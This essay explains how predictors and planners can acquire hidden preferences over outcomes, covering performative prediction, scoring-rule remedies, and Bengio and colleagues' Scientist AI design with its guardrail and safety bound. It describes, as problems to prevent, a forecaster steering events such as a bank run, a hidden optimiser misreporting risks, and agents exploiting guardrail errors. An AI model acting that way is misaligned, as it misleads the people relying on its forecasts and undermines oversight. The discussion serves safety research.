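A planner can produce wishful forecasts even if neither component is biased. Suppose the forager considers 100 routes, each truly worth 5, and its estimates have random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3. It picks the route with the highest estimate, which will be about 12.5 on average. The estimates are unbiased as a group, but the planner has picked the most overestimated route. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar routes, it will tend to choose those, and some of them may be worse than the river.

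Training a policy inside a world model repeats this selection many times. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how false images from a robot world model bias the reward and make training unstable. It adds a component that estimates how reliable the predicted images are for the given actions, so that doubtful predictions change the policy less.

A builder can distinguish this problem from a wishful world model by comparing forecasts with outcomes for two groups of plans, one picked at random and one picked by the planner. A wishful model's forecasts are too optimistic for both groups. If the forecasts are right on average for the random plans but too optimistic for the planner's, the planner is exploiting the model's errors, and making the model's average forecast less optimistic won't fix that.

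### A more accurate model can give worse decisions

The other argument against strict separation is that a world model trained only for accuracy contains no information about which facts matter. Suppose two models forecast three things about the field each day: whether there is a tiger, whether there is mist and whether there is a heron. The true chance is 0.2 for the tiger and 0.8 for each of the others.

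| | Tiger forecast | Mist and heron forecasts | Average log loss per day | Forager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 each | 1.89 | River |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.8 each | 1.80 | Field |

Model B is more accurate overall, so training would favour it. But its tiger forecast is 0.02, so the forager crosses the field, as it did with the villagers' record. The forager makes the right choice with Model A, even though that model has no information about mist or herons.

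Robot experiments show a similar mismatch. Xu and colleagues' repaired model forecast failure better, but its average task success rate was 96.55 per cent, compared with 96.80 per cent for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. In another test, the training that produced the widest gap between the values of original and altered actions reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Better forecasts may still help a system that uses them to reject bad plans, but these results don't show that.

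One response is to train the world model and the policy together for reward. *Mismatched No More* (2021) does this and shows that the best world model for its simpler objective differs from the true one because it weights each history's probability by its reward. If two histories are equally likely and earn 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so it predicts an average reward of 2.5 when the true average is 2. The method adjusts the reward to compensate, so its estimate of the policy's performance is still a valid lower bound. But forecasts made with the world model alone would be too optimistic.

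A milder remedy is to use the ordering to decide which forecasts the world model must get right, without biasing them towards any outcome. The designer could count the loss on every tiger forecast ten times, whether or not a tiger appears. Model A's loss is then 6.39 and Model B's is 8.99, so training favours Model A, and the best forecast for a tiger is still 0.2. If the designer counts only the days when a tiger appears ten times, the best forecast rises to 0.71. Giving those days one twentieth of their normal weight instead brings back the wishful forecast of 0.012.

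For most systems that plan, a separate evaluator is therefore the better starting point. The world model's training should give extra weight to the questions that matter and include plenty of failures. The designer still has to test the two components together, because a planner can exploit errors that look harmless when either component is examined alone.

| Where the ordering sits | Symptom | Check |
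|---|---|---|
| World model | It predicts success for actions that fail, most noticeably where success is rare | Run actions chosen in advance and compare the results with the forecasts, counting false alarms as well as missed failures |
| Language model used as a source of facts | Its answers follow the user's opinion, and its confidence exceeds its accuracy | Ask the same question with opposite opinions, and compare confidence with the share of correct answers |
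| Observation channel | The agent's score rises while conditions in the world do not improve | Measure the result with an instrument the agent can't alter |
| Value function or policy | The agent skilfully pursues something that accompanied the reward in training | Separate the two in a test, as with the coin and the end of the level |
| Separate evaluator | Chosen plans turn out worse than predicted, or the evaluator passes failed results | Compare forecasts for chosen and random plans, and have people score a sample of results again |

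## Scoring a predictor whose predictions change the outcome

Keeping the ordering in a separate evaluator helps only if the predictor has no ordering of its own. One objection is that every trained predictor has one, because a loss with its sign flipped is a reward, so training a predictor amounts to training a system to earn reward.

*Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay on language models, accepts much of this. A builder could train a predictor by reinforcement learning, using a reward that imitates the usual loss, and should eventually get an equivalent result, though less efficiently. An observer could also find a utility function that fits the predictor, as one could for any policy. The essay still calls it misleading to treat such a system as an agent with a utility function. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* describes the loss as an unusually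 dense reward, because training immediately compares every output with a correct answer.

A commenter on *Implied "utilities" of simulators* objects to calling this number a reward, because rewards and utilities apply to states of the world, whereas the loss applies to the system's outputs. Outputs are part of the world too, but counting them as outcomes makes the claim that the loss is a reward empty, as it does for claims about utility functions over whole histories. For safety, it matters whether a predictor ranks the events it forecasts, which depends on the scoring rule and on whether the forecasts can affect those events.

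### What a proper scoring rule ranks

Suppose a village keeps a store of food for the winter, and a forecaster reports a probability $p$ that it will run out before spring. The *quadratic loss* is $(1-p)^2$ if the store runs out and $p^2$ if it lasts. If the true chance of running out is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Both sides multiply out to $q-2pq+p^2$. On the right, only the first term contains $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. So whatever the true chance is, reporting it gives a lower expected loss than reporting anything else.

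A *proper scoring rule* is one under which reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The quadratic loss and the log loss are both strictly proper. If the true chance of an event is 0.2, reports of 0.2, 0.3 and 0 have expected quadratic losses of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.20, so the rule ranks reports, given the chance of the event.

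The other term, $q(1-q)$, is the loss that remains even when the report is correct. It is 0.09 if the store has a 0.1 chance of running out and 0.25 if the chance is 0.5, so some winters are easier to forecast than others. This term doesn't affect which report is best as long as the forecaster can't influence $q$. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in 1956, stating that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

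### A forecast that empties the store

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose villagers take extra food home when they hear that the store may run out, so that reporting a probability $p$ of running out makes the true probability $q=0.1+0.8p$. Substituting this into the formula for expected squared error gives an expected loss of $0.1+0.6p-0.6p^2$.

| Report | True chance after the report | Loss from error, $(p-q)^2$ | Remaining loss, $q(1-q)$ | Expected loss |
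|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Only a report of 0.5 is still correct after the villagers have heard it, and it has the highest expected loss. Reports of 0 and 1 are both wrong by 0.1, but they have the lowest expected loss because they make the winter more predictable. A forecaster that minimises expected loss can therefore lower its loss by influencing the event. Log loss has the same problem, since the best reports under it are about 0.04 and 0.96.

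This forecaster prefers a predictable winter to an unpredictable one, much as an agent that only avoids surprise prefers a dark room. It has no preference between an empty store and a full one, but only because the numbers are symmetrical. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a less symmetrical example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank. Its readers react so that the true chance of a run becomes

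$$q=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all *fixed points*, meaning that each is correct once published. Under quadratic loss, however, the best report is 1, which makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and has an expected loss of 0.054. The best report that keeps most depositors calm is about 0.03, with an expected loss of 0.078. A forecaster that minimised expected loss would therefore publish 1 and probably cause a run, even though nobody had given it a goal about banks.

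### Why refitting leads to a different report

Suppose many villages hear the same forecast, and each spring a clerk refits it to the share of stores that ran out over the winter. If the first report is 0, a tenth of the stores run out, so the next report is 0.1. The following reports are 0.18 and 0.244, and after ten refits the report is 0.446, approaching 0.5. Each refit lowers the loss on last winter's record, but the expected loss for the coming winter rises from 0.10 towards 0.25.

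The two forecasters differ because a change in the report affects the expected loss in two ways, which appear as separate terms in its slope:

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=2(p-q)+(1-2p)\,\frac{dq}{dp}.$$

The first term comes from moving the report closer to the true chance or further from it, and the second from changing the true chance itself. At a report of 0.6, the true chance is 0.58, so the first term is 0.04 and the second is −0.16. Last winter's outcomes are already fixed, so the clerk uses only the first term and lowers the report. A forecaster that minimises its expected loss uses the sum, −0.12, and raises the report towards 1.

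Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training also leaves out the second term, even when the system's own forecasts influenced the outcomes. The training program adjusts the forecast to fit the outcome that occurred, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. The second term returns if the program instead tries different forecasts and reinforces those that scored best, as many reinforcement learning methods do. It also returns if a builder compares several training set-ups by their accumulated scores and keeps the best, even if each set-up leaves the term out. An assessor therefore needs to know how training used the loss as well as which loss it used.

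Refitting doesn't guarantee a good result. In the bank example, a refitted forecast that starts at 0.5 settles at 0.1, but one that starts at 0.7 settles at 0.9 and makes a run very likely. Refitting may also never settle. If a report of $p$ made the true chance $1-p$, a forecast starting at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Refitting converges from any starting point if changing the report always changes the true chance by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in the report.

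Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a prediction market can also end up close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight. No trader can move the published forecast much, so each does best to treat the event's chance as given.

### Remedies that limit steering

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to reward accuracy for some kinds of influence a forecast can have on the outcome. This holds even when there is only one fixed point (a forecast that matches the probability it brings about) and the world dampens the forecast's effect. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both the best-scoring report and a fixed point.

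They also prove limits on the error. For quadratic loss and a yes-or-no event, if changing the report $p$ by one percentage point changes the true chance by at most $L$ points, then the best-scoring report differs from the true chance by at most $L\,|p-0.5|$. For example, if $L$ is only 0.2 and the fixed point is 0.8, the best-scoring report is 0.9. That report makes the true chance 0.82, so even this weak influence produces an error of 0.08.

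Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with random linear influence of the forecast on the outcome probabilities. In the 948 cases that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Sizeable errors are therefore common in the model, but the simulations don't measure how strongly real forecasts affect events.

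For yes-or-no events, other rules can make the error as small as the designer wants, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules. One rule of this kind gives an expected score of

$$e^{Kp}\,[1+K(q-p)],$$

where higher is better and $K$ is a constant that the designer chooses. In the village, the best report under this rule is $0.5+4/K$. With $K=80$, the forecaster reports 0.55 and the true chance becomes 0.54. The forecast is nearly correct, but the forecaster has still raised the chance of an empty store from 0.50 to 0.54, because higher reports can earn much larger scores.

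This accuracy requires a very uneven score. With $K=80$, the score penalizes the same small error about 600,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A system trained on this score might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight limit on error has a similar imbalance. For three outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

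In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty grows as the forecast moves away from the event's original probability. In one of Chan's models, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early. In the other, extreme forecasts move the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote.

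Chan proves that in both models, with any strictly proper rule and any size of penalty, honest reporting is optimal only if the original chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Larger penalties reduce the error, however. In the drift model with an influence of 0.2 and an original chance of 0.8, the best report under quadratic loss is 0.9 without an audit. It falls to 0.811 if the expected penalty is five times the squared distance between the report and 0.8.

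### Remedies that remove the reason to steer

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and keeping the audit. The forecaster's report then affects its payoff only through the expected penalty, which is lowest when the report is honest. But the auditor needs an independent way to detect wrong probabilities, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Honestly reporting the original chance also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In Chan's election model, suppose a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning before anyone publishes a forecast. Publishing 0.9 reduces the chance to 0.644. The forecaster passes the audit, but anyone who relies on the forecast will overestimate the candidate's chance by 0.256.

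Boeken and colleagues instead score the error alone. The reason to steer comes from the remaining loss, $q(1-q)$, so they subtract an estimate of it. If $n$ villages hear the same report and a share $\hat q$ of their stores run out, the score is

$$(\hat q-p)^2-\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}.$$

If the stores run out independently with the same chance $q$, this score averages exactly $(p-q)^2$, even with only two villages. A report of 0 or 1 then has an expected loss of 0.01 and a report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0, so the forecaster does best to report 0.5. In the bank example, all three fixed points score equally well, so the forecaster has no reason to favour or avoid a run.

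This remedy needs several outcomes that follow the same forecast, and a single election provides only one. It also assumes that the forecaster knows what chance each report would produce. Suppose the newspaper's AI knows that a report of 0.1 makes the chance of a run exactly 0.1, but thinks a report of 0.9 is equally likely to make it 0.8 or 1. Its expected loss is 0 for the first report and 0.01 for the second, so it again has a reason to steer towards situations it understands.

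### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also say what would follow from each possible response to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from a pandemic. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing, which keeps cases low. Otherwise, it doesn't impose distancing and there are many cases. No single probability is correct, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

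The pair works because, once the government has chosen its response, the forecast doesn't affect cases. Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast-invariance*. If a designer knows only which variables can affect which, forecast-invariance is exactly the condition that guarantees a correct forecast exists. Forecast-invariance fails if the list of responses is too coarse. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying the dishes. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant could lead the professor to order something cheaper there.

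Even when forecast-invariance holds, the forecaster may gain by influencing which response people choose. Hudson and Boeken et al. both use an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to fishing pools. The chance of a catch is 0.5 at pool A and 0.25 at pool B, and the village goes wherever the forecast is higher. If the forecaster is honest, the village goes to A and the expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If it falsely reports 0.2 for A, the village goes to B and the expected loss is only 0.1875. The false forecast also goes undiscovered because nobody fishes at A.

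Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule removes this incentive for every way people might respond to forecasts. One remedy is to choose pools partly at random and give more weight to the scores for rarely chosen pools. This removes the incentive if every pool has some chance of being chosen and the scorer knows those chances. But the village must sometimes go to a pool it believes is terrible. If one of the possible responses could be catastrophic, nobody should agree to choose among them at random.

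Another remedy rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the village, for example with one point per catch. The forecaster then expects the most reward when the village chooses A, which is also the village's best choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score also makes it report the correct chance for A, if the designer knows a minimum difference in expected value between any two choices. The forecaster now has the village's own ordering over outcomes, so it has no reason to mislead the village. But someone has to write that ordering down, with all the difficulties of writing a reward function, and the remedy doesn't suit a designer who wanted a predictor without an ordering.

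Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. Sending the village to a pool that is easier to predict now improves everyone's accuracy equally, so no predictor's score rises. Suppose both predictors report 0.2 for A. If one of them switches to the honest 0.5, and the village uses the most favourable forecast for each pool, the village goes to A. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.25 and the other 0.34, which gives the honest predictor an expected score of 0.09.

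With this way of choosing, Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the village takes the action it prefers most and all the predictors report honestly about that action. An equilibrium is a set of reports where no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum competition can achieve this. The predictors don't have to be accurate about actions the village doesn't take, but the village can give them a reason to be if it is willing to choose at random among acceptable actions.

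The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor understood pool B better than its rival, it could expect to win there, so it would again have a reason to send the village to B. Hudson lists differences in information as a topic for further theoretical work.

Hudson tested the idea in a very small simulation, with eight actions and eight outcomes, and the results were encouraging. Training took account of how forecasts influenced the choice of action. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the simulated decision-maker's results levelled off early. Accuracy and results both kept improving with competition. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model also removed steering that the model had already learned, and did so faster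 than training in which forecasts had no influence on the choice.

### When a predictor acquires an ordering

A predictor acquires an ordering over outcomes if three conditions hold. First, its forecasts can change events or which action people take. Second, some process selects forecasts, or the systems that make them, by the scores they receive after that change. Third, the best available score is better for some outcomes than for others. Under quadratic loss, for example, it is better for predictable winters than for unpredictable ones.

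This selection can happen unintentionally. Hudson notes that a model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Developers might also keep the models that perform best, or customers might buy them. A model trained only on historical data might start to steer outcomes once it is deployed and has information that its forecasts affect them. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such selection by training on fixed data and treating a published prediction as an intervention.

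The resulting ordering need not resemble anything people want. It can favour a bank run because the run is easier to forecast.

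## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

A predictor trained on a finished record can't improve its score by causing a bank run. But most available training records are things people wrote, often to persuade someone or get something they wanted. A system that learns to continue such writing may pick up the writers' aims along with their facts. Bengio and colleagues have the most developed design for avoiding both problems. They call the system *Scientist AI* and its central component the *Predictor*.

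A user gives the Predictor a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and it returns $Q(y\mid x)$, its probability that $y$ is true given $x$. For example, $y$ might be "the store will run out before spring" and $x$ "the harvest was poor".

### Recording who said what

Before training, a program rewrites every source as two kinds of statements, each either true or false. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, with details such as the date. If a villager writes in a letter that the field is safe, the program records "On 3 May the villager wrote that the field is safe." Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as a true statement that a named source wrote it.

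The program treats a source as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as a factual observation. This is the safer default. If the program files a claim as a fact, the Predictor's target gives that claim a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. If the program files a measurement as a claim, the Predictor loses some evidence but can still assign the measurement a high probability.

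Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record of that statement is evidence that the company made it, but does not establish whether the product is safe.

### A hidden variable for the truth

Labelling the records isn't enough, because the system could still learn only what people tend to say. Suppose the village elders want food from the field, so they call it safe every day, whether or not there is a tiger. A system that continues the elders' sentences will give "safe" a probability near 1. Somebody about to cross the field needs the probability that it is safe, which is 0.8.

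Bengio and colleagues therefore add a *latent variable*, whose value is not shown in the data. For each record that somebody claimed $x$, the Predictor must also assign a probability to $x$ itself. Training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps explain the records. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that when many people say the Earth is flat, the system should find a better explanation than a flat Earth, such as a group of people who share a false belief.

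Hidden facts are useful to the Predictor because they explain why separate sources agree. Suppose there is a tiger in the field on 20 per cent of days, and three scouts visit separately, each giving a correct report 80 per cent of the time. A model with a hidden variable for the tiger assigns a probability of 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.109 to all three scouts reporting a tiger. A model that treats the reports as unrelated assigns 0.32 to each report of a tiger, and so only 0.32³ = 0.033 to all three. The scouts will agree more often than the second model predicts, so the first fits the record better over many days.

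A rumour could also explain why scouts agree, so the variable labelled "there is a tiger in the field" might come to mean "people say there is a tiger in the field". Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage this, because a real tiger also explains tracks and injuries, which a rumour doesn't. But they list this as an assumption that builders should test. One test is to ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or somebody's claim about it. Others check whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

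### The Bayesian target

Training pushes the Predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting beliefs on the data. If $P_0$ is the starting beliefs, called the *prior*, and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records, the target is

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

For example, suppose tigers visit the field either one day in five or one day in 50, and both rates have a prior probability of 0.5. Ten days pass without a tiger. The chance of that is 0.107 at the first rate and 0.817 at the second, so the posterior probability of the first rate is 0.12. The chance of a tiger tomorrow is then 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 0.04. The calculation doesn't depend on whether tigers are bad or on what villagers will do when they hear the forecast.

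In the full design, the competing hypotheses are causal models of the world, and the prior might favour those with shorter descriptions. Nobody could calculate the posterior over these models exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero when the network matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, but they leave its exact formula open. They call the Predictor *honest* if it reports this posterior without any strategy, though an honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

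A second trained component, the *Explainer*, helps with harder questions by proposing hidden statements that might matter. If the question is whether the store will run out, the Explainer might propose "the harvest was poor". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives the store a 0.7 chance of running out after a poor harvest and 0.1 after a good one. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the user can inspect the steps behind it.

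Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. But they suggest experiments starting from one could provide early evidence about the method.

### What training must ignore

*Consequence-invariant training* never favours a candidate predictor because of what its predictions would cause once deployed. This rule applies to the loss, the training updates, and the choice between *checkpoints* (copies of the network saved at different stages of training).

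The rule has to cover how developers choose between checkpoints as well as the loss. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts a 0.5 chance that village stores will run out, and another forecasts 1. If a developer releases both in villages that react to forecasts as before, the second will have the lower expected loss. A developer who keeps it for that reason has selected a forecast that causes nine in ten stores to run out. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to compare checkpoints only by measures that depend on the fixed dataset.

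The rule also forbids developers from rewarding effects that somebody merely predicts or wants, even good ones. For example, they can't prefer a checkpoint because its forecasts would save lives. But the Predictor can learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own published answers. If the developers later observe what those answers caused, they can add the observations to a larger dataset for a new training run.

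The mathematical version of the rule requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has a matching symmetry, and they illustrate it with a marker on a line whose next step, left or right, depends partly on a published forecast. If left and right are interchangeable under the prior, a Predictor with the symmetry can't push the marker towards 3 from both sides, because any pull towards 3 must come with an equal pull towards −3 on the other side of zero. The Predictor could still steer the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

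The symmetry therefore rules out only some steering. Bengio and colleagues also say that the symmetry is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and that they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

### The ordering in the surrounding code

Bengio and colleagues put the ordering in the *scaffold*, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. A person first names a harmful event, $H$. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if it answers and how likely $H$ is if it abstains. It then calculates the rise in log-odds,

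$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{answer}}}{1-p_{\text{answer}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}},$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$. This check is the *guardrail*.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 0.01 if the system abstains. If answering would raise that chance to 0.011, the log-odds would rise by 0.10, so the scaffold answers. If answering would raise it to 0.02, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, so the scaffold abstains. The Predictor supplies the probabilities, while the choice of $H$ and $\alpha$ determines whether answering ranks above abstaining. In an example from Lu and Bengio, the Predictor estimates whether a software patch would fix a fault, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness, and the deployment code compares these estimates with thresholds that people set.

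The choice of log-odds also involves a value judgement. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the rule allows an answer to raise the chance of harm from 0.01 to just over 0.016, or from 0.50 to 0.62, so it treats an increase of 0.6 percentage points like an increase of 12. It also ignores benefits, so it would withhold an answer that slightly increased the risk of $H$ but fed the whole village.

Abstaining must also be the safe option. If villagers rely on the system to warn them about tigers, saying nothing could get somebody killed, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

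The scaffold must also choose among forecasts that would each be accurate if published, such as the 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 chances of a bank run. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, audited criteria, for example choosing the forecast with the lowest chance of harm.

Putting these choices in code makes them easier to inspect and change than a preference encoded in a network, but somebody still has to make them well. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their definition of harm, $H$, doesn't need to be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their safety analysis, and training never optimises for it.

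### The safety bound

Training will stop before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, so the Predictor might still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They measure this rise using the posterior's probabilities, so a hazard that isn't evident in the data may not count.

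To bound the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor, they group Predictors into narrow bands with similar losses. $R$ is the largest dangerous share in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. $C$ is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

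| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per 10 million | Factor from training | Dangerous after training, per 10 million | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.09 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |

The largest share before training is 4 in 10 million and the largest factor is 8, so the bound is 32 in 10 million. The actual chance is about 9 in 10 million, which is the average of the shares after training, weighted by the last column. The bound holds because no band's share after training can exceed $C\times R$, so their average can't either.

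The bound is useful only if both numbers are small. If training multiplied the dangerous share in the low band by a million instead of 8, the actual chance would be 0.09 and the bound would be 0.4. Bengio and colleagues say that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be calculated directly in practice. Random sampling wouldn't help much with the low band, because a network with random settings almost never predicts well.

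They expect $R$ to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If each mistake independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be $10^{-20000}$.

That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one network produces all 10,000 judgements, so errors in them could share a cause. If one network in 1,000 had learned that gradual manipulation is harmless, about 1 in 1,000 networks could be dangerous. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on how often dangerous errors share a cause.

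An appendix makes this dependence explicit. Within one band, it limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to

$$e^{K+K_0+\log N-d\Psi}.$$

$K$ measures how strongly the features that guide training happen to single out dangerous Predictors. $K_0$ measures how far the initial random networks are skewed towards them, $N$ is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and $d\Psi$ measures how rare each pattern is. If the four terms were 12, 3, 5 and 40, the bound would be $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. If shared causes reduced $d\Psi$ to 15, the bound would be $e^5$, or 148, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that $d\Psi$ can shrink sharply if the dangerous errors lie in directions that many networks with similar losses share.

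### Proofs, assumptions and exclusions

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior has the symmetry that consequence-invariance requires | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C\times R$ | Proved, given a finite limit on how much training enriches the dangerous share |
| Confidence that the posterior doesn't share becomes vanishingly rare as training continues | Proved, given that training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
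| Training does converge in this way | Assumed |
| Hidden variables mean what their wording says | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| $R$ and $C$ are small | Argued but not proved |
| Deploying the posterior itself behind the guardrail would be safe enough | Assumed |

The last assumption matters because many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.096, which is the increase when the probability of harm goes from 0.01 to 0.011. Each answer would be acceptable under a threshold of 0.5. But if their effects added up, they would raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to about 0.99. A builder would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

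Bengio and colleagues leave out harm from misuse, attacks through malicious queries, deliberately distorted data, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave out interactions between several Predictors and the safety of agents built from one. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, calls the chance of training a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate that chance for any real network or show that any such network meets the conditions.

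### A goal inside the network

Training for accuracy might accidentally produce a network that contains an optimiser with its own goal. Such a network could answer most questions well but misreport risks when that served its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies regardless of what causes the errors. A hidden optimiser would still have to produce a rare pattern of mistakes, and training would not reward it for the resulting harm. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder for such an optimiser to carry out a long-running scheme.

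This is a good reason not to expect training to push a predictor toward a harmful goal, but it is weaker evidence that one won't arise by accident. A single goal is a shared cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, even without memory, because the network uses the same settings for every question. The bound would cover such networks, but its size depends on how common they are among accurate predictors, which nobody has measured.

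### Beliefs the system can't put into words

A network might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. For example, it might detect an approaching tiger from an unnamed pattern in birdsong, yet never use this information when someone asks about tigers. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The design addresses part of the problem by having the Explainer write its reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and those probabilities contribute to the final answer. If the reasons don't support the conclusion, the inconsistency raises the loss. Bengio claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

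Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could have beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that their safety bound doesn't require fully solving this problem, because a network that used hidden beliefs to cause harm would still have to make coordinated errors. Like their reply about hidden optimisers, this argument assumes that such errors are rare, but no one has measured how rare they are.

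### Rewriting the sources and learning causes

Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. If a report says "our cameras recorded tigers on 20 days", the program has to decide whether this is a measurement or only somebody's claim about one. Treating doubtful cases as claims reduces the risk of accepting something false as certain, but it leaves fewer observed facts to give the hidden variables their intended meanings.

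*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an informal essay on what seems to be an earlier version of the proposal, warns that training on human text could again produce a system able to play a malicious character. The 2026 design is meant to prevent this by having the Predictor explain what people wrote instead of continuing it, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a trained network.

The essay also argues that a system can't discover causes without acting or making causal assumptions. The villagers' record of field crossings, which leaves out the tracks, is an example. One commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually precede effects. A Predictor could also learn from experiments that other people have recorded. If the record contains no suitable experiment, an honest Predictor should remain uncertain until somebody runs one.

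### Agents built on top

A predictor can easily become part of an agent. A scaffold can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and choose the one with the highest probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his research programme includes plans to build agents from the same principles, with questions about safety as well as the user's goal.

The safety bound doesn't cover such an agent. Like the forager that chose the best-looking of 100 routes, an agent that compares thousands of actions will tend to pick those whose safety the Predictor overestimates. Under the safety argument, harmful errors should be uncoordinated, but this agent's search would select for them.

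Bengio acknowledges that a capable policy could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would help with wrong answers that the Predictor rates as unreliable, but not with those it rates as reliable.

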